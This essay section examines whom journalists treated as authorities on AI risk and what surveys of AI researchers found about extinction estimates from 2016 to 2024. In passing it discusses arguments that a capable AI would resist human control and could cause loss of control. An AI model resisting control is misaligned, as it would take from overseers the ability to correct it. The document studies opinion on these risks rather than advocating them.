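The Future of Life Institute answered the charge of distraction by saying that it was also deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs, and had supported laws against such harms. Bengio had worked on AI ethics for years, and had helped to launch a declaration on responsible AI in Montreal in 2017. He asked whether anyone would ignore future sea levels because climate change was already causing droughts. He also claimed that fear of extinction had done more than any earlier effort to speed up regulation, and so to help with present harms. He cited statements by Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak, but these were not laws, and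 he could not show that fear of extinction, rather than some other fear, had prompted them.

Kak's criticism was about who got to speak, and the replies barely addressed it, though Bengio conceded that a small and unrepresentative group, mostly white men with computer science degrees from rich countries, controlled much of AI. He wanted "all the voices" in the discussion. Documents from that spring partly support Kak. The Center for AI Safety divided its signers into AI scientists and others and put the scientists first, but it also recruited philosophers, lawyers, climate scientists and a former president of Estonia. People who studied how AI affects workers or defendants were much less prominent.

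Gebru had a better record than Hinton on what AI was already doing to people, though not on whether a future machine could escape control. Newspapers tended to treat "the dangers of AI" as one subject with one set of experts, and to treat a "godfather" of the field as the highest authority on it. The quarrel continued long afterwards. Futurism reported from a later NeurIPS conference that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked in her keynote whether researchers were having "the wrong nightmares".

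### The same expertise, eight years earlier

Hinton and Bengio were already experts on neural networks in 2015, when they played down the danger. If their knowledge was good enough to trust in 2023, it is fair to ask why it had led them to the opposite view in 2015.

The most charitable explanation is that both men learned something. Scientists are supposed to change their minds when the evidence changes, and in 2015 no program could hold a conversation. Their new view was also uncomfortable for them. A researcher who says his life's work may be dangerous is more credible than one who says it is wonderful, although, as Whittaker pointed out, people also tend to admire someone who repents.

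New evidence only partly explains why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds. They learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 how fast AI was progressing. But the argument that a capable machine would resist control had not changed since Russell and Nick Bostrom made it, and Google was already training many copies of a model and averaging their changes in 2012, the year before Hinton went to work there. Bengio's earlier calm was based on a forecast of when such machines would arrive, and by his own account he had not been paying enough attention to the possibility of losing control. To outsiders, his calm sounded like an expert judgement that the danger was small.

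Bengio and Hinton were as well placed as anyone to predict when human-level AI would arrive, and Shane Legg, who had predicted it for the mid-2020s, knew no more about neural networks than they did. Yet they now thought their own earlier estimates had been wrong by decades. That is a reason to be less confident in their new dates too, which could be either too early or too late.

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for the same work but did not share their alarm, so the prize cannot settle the matter. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superhuman AI, treats the split as a warning in itself. It argues that engineers in a mature field do not disagree like this about what their machines will do, and that a field this immature should not be building ever more powerful ones. The claim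 about mature fields is persuasive, but experts would also disagree like this about a danger that did not exist if nobody could test for it.

A reader who deferred to the three men in 2015 would have believed that superhuman AI was far away and that a few people should study the risk. It was reasonable to believe that on their authority. It was less reasonable to be sure of it, because their opinion rested on a forecast that new machines could overturn. Suppose such a reader had thought there was a 20% chance that the pioneers would one day become alarmed, and would in that case have put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, but otherwise at 0.5%. The reader's estimate in 2015 should already have been

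$$0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 0.5\% = 2.4\%,$$

nearly five times the reassuring figure.

The same reasoning applies to someone who became alarmed in May 2023 because Hinton had, since Hinton could change his mind again. That person had good reason to believe Hinton and Bengio that machines were improving much faster than specialists had expected, and that digital systems can learn in ways people cannot. But Bengio had only just begun to study whether anyone could control such machines, and LeCun still disagreed with him about it.

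## Whom the press quoted on AI

Most people who heard about Hinton's change of mind in 2023 heard about it from the news, because journalists chose to quote him. People remember famous episodes like that one because they are unusual, so they are a poor guide to how journalists usually choose sources. Several teams of researchers have instead counted names and quotations across hundreds or thousands of articles. Most of them studied news about AI in general, not just its dangers, so their results show whom journalists treated as authorities on AI but are only a rough guide to whom they believed about extinction.

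### Academics with company ties

In 2019 Scott Brennen and three colleagues at Oxford examined which AI academics got into the news. For the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, they listed the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the US. They found the names on Google Scholar, where researchers describe their own specialities, and kept only people with a university email address. They then searched a news database for each name alongside AI-related words. The search covered 34 British and 80 American outlets from September 1980 to September 2019.

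Citations roughly measure a researcher's standing among peers. If journalists had chosen academics by that standard, each group's share of news mentions would have been close to its share of citations.

| Group | Share of UK mentions | Share of UK citations | Share of US mentions | Share of US citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most mentioned academics | 76.9% | 9.1% | 70% | 7.9% |
| Ten most cited academics | 7.5% | 27.4% | 3.6% | 20.2% |
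| Academics with industry ties (20 in the UK, 29 in the US) | 56.6% | 15% | 71.9% | 19.3% |
| Academics the news never mentioned | 0% | 54.7% | 0% | 52.1% |

Across both countries, the academics with industry ties received 64.8% of the mentions and 18.3% of the citations. Twelve of the 300 academics received 64.1% of all mentions. Nine of those 12 had strong industry ties, and two were philosophers.

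Brennen and colleagues also fitted a negative binomial regression, a statistical model for counts in which most people have few or none and a handful have a great many. They used it to estimate how citations, field, length of career, gender and industry ties each related to news mentions when the other factors stayed the same. Industry ties were the best predictor, and citations had no statistically significant link with mentions. Academics with industry ties had an estimated 34.6 times as many mentions as those without in Britain and 20.6 times as many in the US, but these estimates are very uncertain. Without adjusting for the other factors, the average academic with industry ties had between eight and nine times as many mentions as the average academic without in Britain, and nearly eleven times as many in the US.

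A few people can change such results substantially. Only 18 of the 300 academics were women. The eight women in the US received 11.4% of American mentions, while the ten in Britain received 1.4% of British mentions.

The count cannot show whether press mentions of AI academics grew relative to those of famous outsiders. Musk and Hawking were not on the lists because they were not AI academics. The totals also combine 39 years of mentions, so they don't show a trend. It is sometimes reasonable for journalists to pass over the most cited researcher. Someone who wrote a much-cited paper on image recognition may be bad at explaining AI to the public and may never have thought about its dangers.

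### Why reporters went back to the same people

The Reuters Institute team interviewed British technology journalists to help explain the numbers. Publicity was part of the explanation. One journalist estimated getting at least one email a day that mentioned AI, and several said they regularly wrote stories from press releases, though others strongly denied doing so. University press offices often could not match companies' spending on publicity.

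The link could also run the other way, with some researchers getting company jobs because they were already well known. Technology companies had been hiring prominent academics, sometimes part-time.

Reporters on deadline also return to people who speak well, because finding a new source takes time and may not produce a usable quotation. One reporter said that journalists stick with such a person "for maybe too long". A tabloid reporter admitted to reworking quotations that other outlets had gathered, and called the practice close to stealing.

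That last habit bears on Goldman's point about independence. A reader who sees the same researcher quoted in ten newspapers may think that ten editors separately judged the researcher to be an authority. If nine of them took the quotation from the first, the reader has evidence of only one editor's judgement, and that editor may have chosen the researcher because he or she was available.

### Extinction warnings in British newspapers

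Nerlich (2023), in a University of Nottingham blog post titled *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, looked only at articles about the danger. On 8 June 2023 she searched a news database for "existential risk" together with AI and found more than 2,000 English-language articles published since 2005. That was too many for a blog post, so she narrowed the search to about 200 articles from British newspapers, the earliest from 2007.

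In 2007 the press quoted the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom. Bostrom kept appearing in the sample after that, but Kurzweil did not. In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees helped set up Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and he and the centre dominated the discussion for a while. Hawking's warnings followed in 2014, and from 2015 Musk appeared more often, alongside Rees and Bostrom. Hinton and Sam Altman of OpenAI did not appear until 2023.

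Some computer scientists had appeared in the press before then. Stuart Russell had signed the 2014 article with Hawking. In January 2015 Nigel Shadbolt, an AI specialist at Oxford, told *The Guardian* that simple programs could do enormous damage if people used them widely enough, just as Ebola and HIV do harm without being able to think. Nerlich describes him as apparently a lone voice in increasingly alarmist coverage.

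Nerlich, reading 200 articles alone, could establish roughly when each name appeared and which ones lasted. The articles show that British newspapers wrote about extinction for years with philosophers, an astronomer, a physicist and an entrepreneur as their main authorities. Each one's share of the quotations can't be established from this work, because Nerlich did not publish counts and 200 articles over 16 years is only about a dozen a year.

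Her search phrase also favoured some people over others. It would match any article that mentioned AI and gave the full name of Rees's centre, which includes "existential risk". It would miss a story that quoted only Musk's "existential threat" or Hawking's remark about the end of the human race, although Musk did use the exact phrase "existential risk" in 2017. The results may therefore overstate Rees's prominence and understate that of the warnings Musk and Hawking gave in 2014. Nerlich wrote that the post only scratched the surface.

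Not everyone quoted prominently in this coverage was alarmed about AI. In 2022 Rees told *The Sunday Telegraph* that people were more likely to suffer from human stupidity than from artificial intelligence.

### Bengio and Hinton were already in the Canadian papers

Canadian journalists had been quoting two of the deep learning pioneers, Bengio and Hinton, for years before 2023, when the pioneers became prominent in the British articles. *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) summarises an analysis of Canadian newspapers from 2012 to 2021. Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times, in 344 articles. Only a handful of politicians and technology leaders, such as Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, appeared more often. Newspapers also relied heavily on Hinton, the computer scientist Joëlle Pineau and the entrepreneur Jean-François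 Gagné. Hawking, the most frequently mentioned critic of AI, appeared 71 times, about a seventh of Bengio's total.

*Entraîner l'actualité*, the full report by Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, drew on interviews with 14 journalists and on software that picks out names and topics. English-language papers mentioned Hinton more often, and French-language ones preferred Bengio. Nearly 45% of the French-language coverage appeared in the business pages, where one would expect articles about investment and new products rather than human extinction. One journalist told the team that the best person to talk about AI was "the one who is actually making it". Karnofsky was challenging this assumption when he compared AI researchers to solar panel developers forecasting the climate.

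These are counts of names, so they include passing references as well as quotations. They still change the account of 2023 somewhat. When Bengio and Hinton began warning about the dangers of AI that year, Canadian newspapers had already been presenting them as authorities on the technology for years, mostly in hopeful articles.

Dandurand and colleagues argued that Bengio, Hinton and Pineau had a vested interest in AI's success after spending their careers on it. They also argued that coverage of the pause letter, which Bengio had signed, was alarmist. These complaints are compatible if their real objection was that the press gave so few people so much space. But Hinton's vested interest was a poor guide to what he would say. Less than two weeks after their article came out, he was in the news for leaving Google to talk about the dangers of AI.

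In the journal article *Freezing out*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) call AI a "cold controversy" in the established press, meaning that newspapers do not usually report the disputes found in research. This description fits the years they studied better than the spring of 2023.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Just before ChatGPT's release, leading American newspapers hardly discussed extinction. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity. The word "superintelligence" almost never appeared, and articles that used it tended to treat the idea as unrealistic. Over half the articles discussed what AI could not yet do.

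Vicsek and colleagues also compared each article's tone with its sources. When reporters cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% of the articles mainly described benefits, compared with 12% when they cited only other people or nobody. University researchers counted as having a stake if they were developing the product themselves. The sources may not have caused the difference in tone, because reporters call a product's makers when they cover its launch and the makers' critics when they cover a scandal. Activists appeared in only eight of the 208 articles.

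Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media’s Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with coverage in the six months after it. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites without paywalls. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. They used software to label each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as someone making a statement or giving a warning. Warnings tripled as a share of all labels, and the share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

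Two people read 400 of these sentences, half from each period, to see what the danger was. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Many of the new sentences were about fraud, cheating in exams and other misuse. Vague references to the risks of AI roughly doubled, and some of these may have been about extinction, but the labels cannot show how many.

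Sentences that reported statements, or that mentioned people in charge of companies or countries, also became more common. Ryazanov and colleagues take this as a sign that experts and leaders had a bigger part in the coverage. This is weaker evidence than a count of names, because the software also labelled a chatbot's output as a statement. The later period ran to 31 May 2023, so it included the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the statement on extinction. These figures don't show how much of the new alarm came from ChatGPT itself and how much from the scientists who reacted to it.

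### Who spoke about chatbots in Germany and New York

The most detailed count of people quoted after ChatGPT's release comes from Germany. *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues, 2026) covers 905 articles on chatbots and similar systems, published in ten newspapers and magazines between November 2022 and April 2024. Software found the names, and a researcher then classified everyone the articles quoted. The articles contained 1,247 appearances by people commenting on these systems. Business accounted for 30.07% of these appearances and science for 29.83%. Counting scientists at laboratories with outside interests, such as Google DeepMind, as business voices raises the business share to 34.4% and lowers the science share to 25.5%.

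Politicians and officials made up only about 12%. Musk, with 33 appearances, and Altman, with 32, were quoted most, and together they had about 5% of the total. Of the people quoted, 83% appeared only once. The Reuters Institute found mentions far more concentrated, with ten academics getting most of them in each country, but the two teams measured different things. Brennen and colleagues started with a fixed list of academics, most of whom the press ignored, whereas the German team counted everyone journalists quoted.

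Lüders and colleagues also sorted people by kind of expertise. Of those they counted as experts, about 41% knew how to build AI systems, 20% studied how the systems work, and 25% assessed the consequences. The last group included lawyers, ethicists, psychologists and the novelist John Grisham. At first newspapers mostly quoted people who had simply tried ChatGPT or expected it to affect them. In April 2023, just after the pause letter, builders and people who assess consequences were each quoted more often than this group. Lüders and colleagues suggest the letter may have led reporters to look for experts, but the change did not last.

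Their category of builders is broad. It includes Altman because he ran OpenAI, whether or not he could have programmed ChatGPT, so some of the 41% had authority over engineers rather than an engineer's knowledge. The two people who tested the classification agreed only often enough to support tentative conclusions. The sample also left out two of Germany's most influential newspapers, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*.

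According to Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the *New York Times* relied much more on industry. In a sample of its AI coverage from January to March 2024, 67% of the people quoted and 61% of those mentioned worked for commercial technology companies. People from civil society organisations made up 3.5% of those mentioned. Barakat noticed that reporters called people from the industry "AI experts" but described a professor at Berkeley as an "outside expert", as if expertise normally came from companies.

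Barakat does not give the number of articles, and a few big company stories could raise the percentage over a period as short as three months. Some of the coverage was about lawsuits and business rivalries, for which reporters have to quote companies. It would be more worrying if reporters also relied mainly on company sources to judge whether the companies' products were safe, but the percentages do not separate safety stories from business ones.

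None of these teams used a single method to track the sources of extinction stories from 2014 to 2024, so nobody can measure the change in authority. Their findings don't fit a simple shift from celebrities to experts. Musk was still the person German newspapers quoted most on chatbots nine years after his remark about summoning a demon, and people with ties to AI companies were prominent in general AI news long before 2023. Some of those people, and some of the scientists journalists already knew, seem to have started talking about catastrophe.

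### Do extinction stories distract readers from present harms?

AI ethics researchers had said for years that stories about extinction draw attention away from harms such as bias and disinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the US. They assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read nothing, and the other three each read five headlines with their opening lines, about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in subject but not in style.

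Participants then rated the risks. The exact questions varied between experiments, but they covered whether AI could cause a problem, how likely the problem was within ten years, and how serious it would be.

Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms also rose slightly, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase could easily be chance. These ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from present harms. In the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, every group thought AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms more likely.

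One result suggested the opposite. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference passed the usual 5% test on its own, but Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, and three or four would have passed by chance even if none were true. After a correction for this, the result fell just short of significance, and it did not recur in the third experiment. That experiment had no British participants, so it could not rule out a small effect in Britain.

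Good evidence shows that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But it covers only the first few minutes after reading, and months of front-page stories might have a different effect. Hoes and Gilardi also varied the subject of the headlines but not who gave the warning, so they did not test whether a warning from Hinton moves readers more than the same warning from Musk.

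Many critics worried more about institutions than about readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but notes that they leave open what happens to research funding and regulators' attention. Survey participants can give every risk a high rating, but a newspaper editor who gives the day's front page to extinction cannot also give it to a faulty system for deciding who gets welfare payments.

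## What surveys of AI researchers found, 2016 to 2024

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has surveyed thousands of AI researchers. She led the surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost the same questions each time. They are the best available check on whether the field as a whole became more worried when some of its most famous members did. Counts of names in newspapers cover only the people reporters quoted, and reporters never call most AI researchers.

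### Whom AI Impacts asked, and what

Grace and her colleagues sent their surveys to people who had recently published at leading AI venues, rather than choosing experts by reputation. The venues were the NeurIPS and ICML conferences in 2016 and 2022, and the team added three more conferences and a journal in 2023.

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts found email addresses for 20,066 authors. In a pilot, it offered payment to one random group of 1,003 and nothing to another, and after comparing the response rates it offered everyone $50. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention danger.

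The surveys defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's definition, which required a machine only to match an ordinary person at most jobs. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and the probability of HLMI by that year. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%.

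For the main question about danger, respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, as in Müller and Bostrom's survey, but here the worst outcome was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Grace ran the survey a fourth time in 2024. In October 2025 she still described the results as "coming soon", so until then the public debate about the series was about the first three waves.

### The expected date moved, and the median risk did not

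Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare the 2022 and 2023 results with those from 2016.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies (response rate) | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median probability of "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median probability of "extremely good" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
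| Share wanting society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the next fourteen months. Researchers' median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% throughout.

The dates varied with how the question was asked. Some respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which ought to happen at about the same time as doing every task. Their combined answer in 2023 was 2116, almost 70 years later than the date for every task. Respondents that year put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away when they named a year for a given probability, and 34 years away when they named a probability for a given year. The dates moved closer after 2022 under both definitions, with the date for every occupation going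 from 2164 to 2116.

The surveys suggest that the typical researcher's estimate of the danger hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, although news coverage made it look as if the experts had changed their minds. In September 2016, *MIT Technology Review* reported that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat. That same year, the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave it a one in twenty chance of turning out extremely badly. In May 2023, news reports said that top AI scientists were warning of extinction, but in October the median researcher's estimate was still one in twenty. Different people seem to have been speaking for the field by then. Its best-known voices on the subject were LeCun, Ng and Etzioni in 2016, and Hinton and Bengio in 2023.

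Researchers may not have known that their spokesmen were unrepresentative. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) found that more than half of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, although their forecasts varied enormously. Someone who told a reporter in 2016 that nobody in the field was worried may have believed it.

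### What a steady median can hide

The median can stay at 5% even when many people change their answers. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. If about a dozen more of the 559 respondents had done so, the median would have been about 10%. Respondents were less alarmed in 2023, when that share fell to 38% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

The drop is surprising because the 2023 survey took place a few months after Hinton left Google and signed the statement on extinction. Adding new venues probably does not explain it, since Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new and old venues held similar opinions. The answers to this question do not show that the pioneers' warnings persuaded many of their colleagues.

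The wording of the question could also hide a real increase in worry, because respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that HLMI would end in disaster. In 2016 she gives it a 20% chance of arriving within 30 years, and in 2023 she gives it 60%. Her estimate of the chance that it arrives in that time and ends in disaster rises from 1% to 3%, but she answers 5% in both surveys. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds mainly about timing, and the typical researcher also came to expect HLMI sooner.

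AI Impacts also did not follow the same individuals. It contacted 1,634 authors in 2016 and about 4,300 in 2022, so most of the people it wrote to the second time cannot have been in the first survey. A steady median could result from older researchers growing more worried while calmer newcomers joined the field, or from the reverse. In 2019, between the two surveys, Baobao Zhang and colleagues put the same kind of question to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 of 2,652 took part. Grace and colleagues report that the median these respondents gave for "extremely bad" was 2%. The medians for authors at those conferences were therefore 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019 and 5% in 2022, and it is hard to say whether worry dipped or the measure is imprecise.

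More researchers came to think the problem deserved work. The surveys included Stuart Russell's summary of the danger, that a machine gives you exactly what you ask for, not what you want. About two thirds of respondents called this at least a moderately important problem in 2016, and 86% did in 2023. The share who thought it was at least as valuable to work on at the time as other problems in AI rose from about a third to 70%. Ng had told an interviewer in 2015 that nothing productive could be done yet. The surveys suggest that many researchers agreed with him then and that far fewer did by 2023.

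Most of this change seems to have happened before ChatGPT. The share who wanted more priority for safety research rose 19 points between 2016 and 2022 and two points the following year. The samples for that question were small in the first two waves (167 and 263 people), but a 19-point rise is much too large to be chance. So the field had come to accept safety research before the public heard about the danger from more famous people. Hinton and Bengio were still publicly calm in those years, when papers such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* were restating the danger as engineering problems.

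### Four wordings in 2023

Besides the question with five outcomes, each respondent in 2023 received one of three direct questions about extinction, chosen at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
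| Future AI advances causing it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" as one of five outcomes, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The mean is far above the median because a minority gave very high answers. If five researchers answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.2%. A speaker can quote the mean to alarm an audience or the median to calm it, but neither describes a view that most researchers share.

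The four results are not quite consistent. Extinction through loss of control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more likely, yet its median was twice as high. No individual contradicted themselves, since different people answered each question. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The five-outcome question had the lowest mean of the four, even though it assumed that HLMI exists, which should, if anything, raise the chance of disaster. People may assign less to the worst outcome when they must divide 100% among five outcomes than when they see it alone.

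In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, so the field as a whole was not pessimistic. Nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. A journalist could accurately report either that most AI researchers expect AI to be good for humanity or that most see at least a 5% chance of something like extinction.

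### Dietterich's refusal

AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, to take its 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". On this view, asking people to estimate the probability of extinction promotes the idea that it is a serious possibility.

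Grace answers several such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She points out that her team varied the wording to see whether it mattered, and tested questions on people who explained their thinking aloud. Half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. Those ratings hardly suggest that the survey was designed to make researchers think only of extinction. Of the eleven scenarios, AI spreading false information drew substantial or extreme concern from the most respondents (86%), followed by manipulation of public opinion (79%).

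This shows that the result does not depend on one loaded sentence. It does not fully answer Dietterich, because all four wordings in the table still mentioned extinction and asked for a figure, and most people will not answer zero when asked for the probability of something.

A team at University College London avoided this by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* described the answers as "a very different story" from the warnings about existential threats. But the two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put a 5% chance on catastrophe and still name disinformation as their greatest worry because it is already happening. The answers show what worries researchers most, but not how likely they consider the dangers they didn't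 mention.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks the danger is very high, remarks in *AI Impacts Survey* that anyone who really saw a 10% chance of human extinction ought to be extremely concerned. Many respondents did not answer as if they believed their own numbers. In 2023, 55% said that other people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Only 5% said that much slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Some may have thought that slower progress would not help, or that the public worries about the wrong dangers. Others may have given a small round number without thinking about what it meant.

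### The people who did not reply

The survey had a response rate of 15%, so it provides no direct evidence about the other 85%. Grace calls the rate broadly typical or high for a survey of this kind. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. She also compares her survey with a similar one that O'Donovan and colleagues published in 2025, which had a response rate of 4%.

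A low rate matters only if the people who stayed away held different views. In a forum thread titled *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano worked out how much damage that could do. Let $x$ be the true share of researchers who see at least a 10% chance of extinction, and suppose they are $k$ times as likely to reply as everyone else. The share in the survey will then be

$$s = \frac{kx}{kx + (1-x)}$$

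If 40% of respondents are worried, and worried researchers are three times as likely to reply, then about 18% of all researchers are worried, which Christiano rounded to 20%. The survey result would be about twice the true share.

Much less than that would shift the median. On the five-outcome question, 58% of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more. If people with that view were just 1.4 times as likely to reply as the rest, only half of all researchers would hold it, and any stronger bias would mean the true median was below 5%. It might then be 2% or 3%, which would still be a remarkable estimate for researchers to give about their own work.

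Grace gives several reasons to doubt that the bias is large:

- The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who began the survey reached the end, so few people left in disgust when they saw the questions about extinction.
- Only about 10% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest of theirs.
- Those who had given the subject little or very little thought also had a median of 5%.
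- Women were less likely to reply and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers invited. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to reply, and they tended to see more risk.

Grace's third point is her best, because it shows that enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce the median. But excluding them does not make up for the sceptics missing from the sample, and a researcher who finds the whole subject foolish may have thought about it a good deal, as Dietterich evidently had. Grace has heard of a few people who refused to take part because of their opinions. A very small informal poll suggested that such people might be about 10% of those who did not reply, though she thinks this unlikely. Even if it were true, the effect on the median would probably be modest.

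Seniority made little difference to how worried researchers were. Among those whose work had more than 1,000 citations, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, about the same as everyone else, though these researchers were only 69% as likely as the average to take part. The share was somewhat lower, at 48%, among people who had spent 20 years or more in their field.

### Can researchers forecast at all?

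Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and should not be treated as a reliable guide to the truth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also notes that the respondents lack a track record on this question.

In the 2016 survey, a change in wording and order made one median answer a thousand times smaller. Researchers who were asked for the chance that machines would be able to do every task within 20 years gave a median of 10%. The median was 0.01% among others who were asked about every occupation, after a series of questions on particular jobs. Grace wrote at the time that the 5% for extremely bad outcomes might turn out to be a "misuse of small probabilities".

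She argues that the surveys are useful even if the forecasts are poor. They show that some people who worked in AI were worried about extinction. People had often assumed that none were, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax. She also argues that governments can't avoid guessing at a technology's effects when they decide to hurry or regulate it.

The surveys show that worry about AI was not confined to outsiders, even as early as 2016. They are much weaker evidence about how dangerous AI is. The median researcher put the chance of disaster at one in twenty, but nobody has shown that researchers' guesses of this sort are any good. Their more checkable predictions, which can be compared with those of skilled forecasters, are a separate matter.

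### Asking different people

Researchers' forecasts varied greatly with their background. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in about 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in about 74. Estimates of the danger vary just as widely among people chosen as experts in other ways.

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed its participants, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That median was five times the one AI Impacts had found among AI researchers. The summit's question covered every cause, whereas AI Impacts had asked only about AI, but the summit's question also set a deadline of 2100. Neither difference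 seems likely to explain the gap. The participants' median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence was 2033.

These people had studied the danger far more closely than the average conference author. They had also chosen their careers because they thought it was serious, so they would probably have given high estimates whether or not it was real. A survey at Harvard suggests how strong this kind of selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people who came to hear about the subject answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. As a group they had no particular expertise, but they were more alarmed than the safety leaders.

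Severin Field's survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that many ordinary AI researchers know too little about the danger to serve as informed judges with no prior commitment to it. Most participants did not know the term "instrumental convergence". Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine learning papers at NeurIPS, and 111 took part, including AI engineers and safety researchers as well as other AI researchers. A sample of 111 with a 10% response rate can't give precise percentages for the field, but it supports the suspicion that many of the researchers whose answers produced the 5% median had never examined the main argument for a higher figure, or the best objections to it.

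A layperson has to choose between safety leaders, who know the arguments but are self-selected, and AI researchers, who are more representative but often have not studied the question. The safety leaders' 25% is more informative about the arguments, while the researchers' 5% is better evidence of what people in the field think when they don't work on AI danger professionally.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research, which could make AI improve ever faster, as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers may have seen more of what the newest systems could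 do, or they may have absorbed their employers' optimism about the product, but we can't tell which from 25 interviews.

Some surveys report high figures because they define catastrophe broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if business continued as usual. Catastrophic outcomes included those causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A severe cyberattack could cost that much without threatening anyone's survival, so these answers are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

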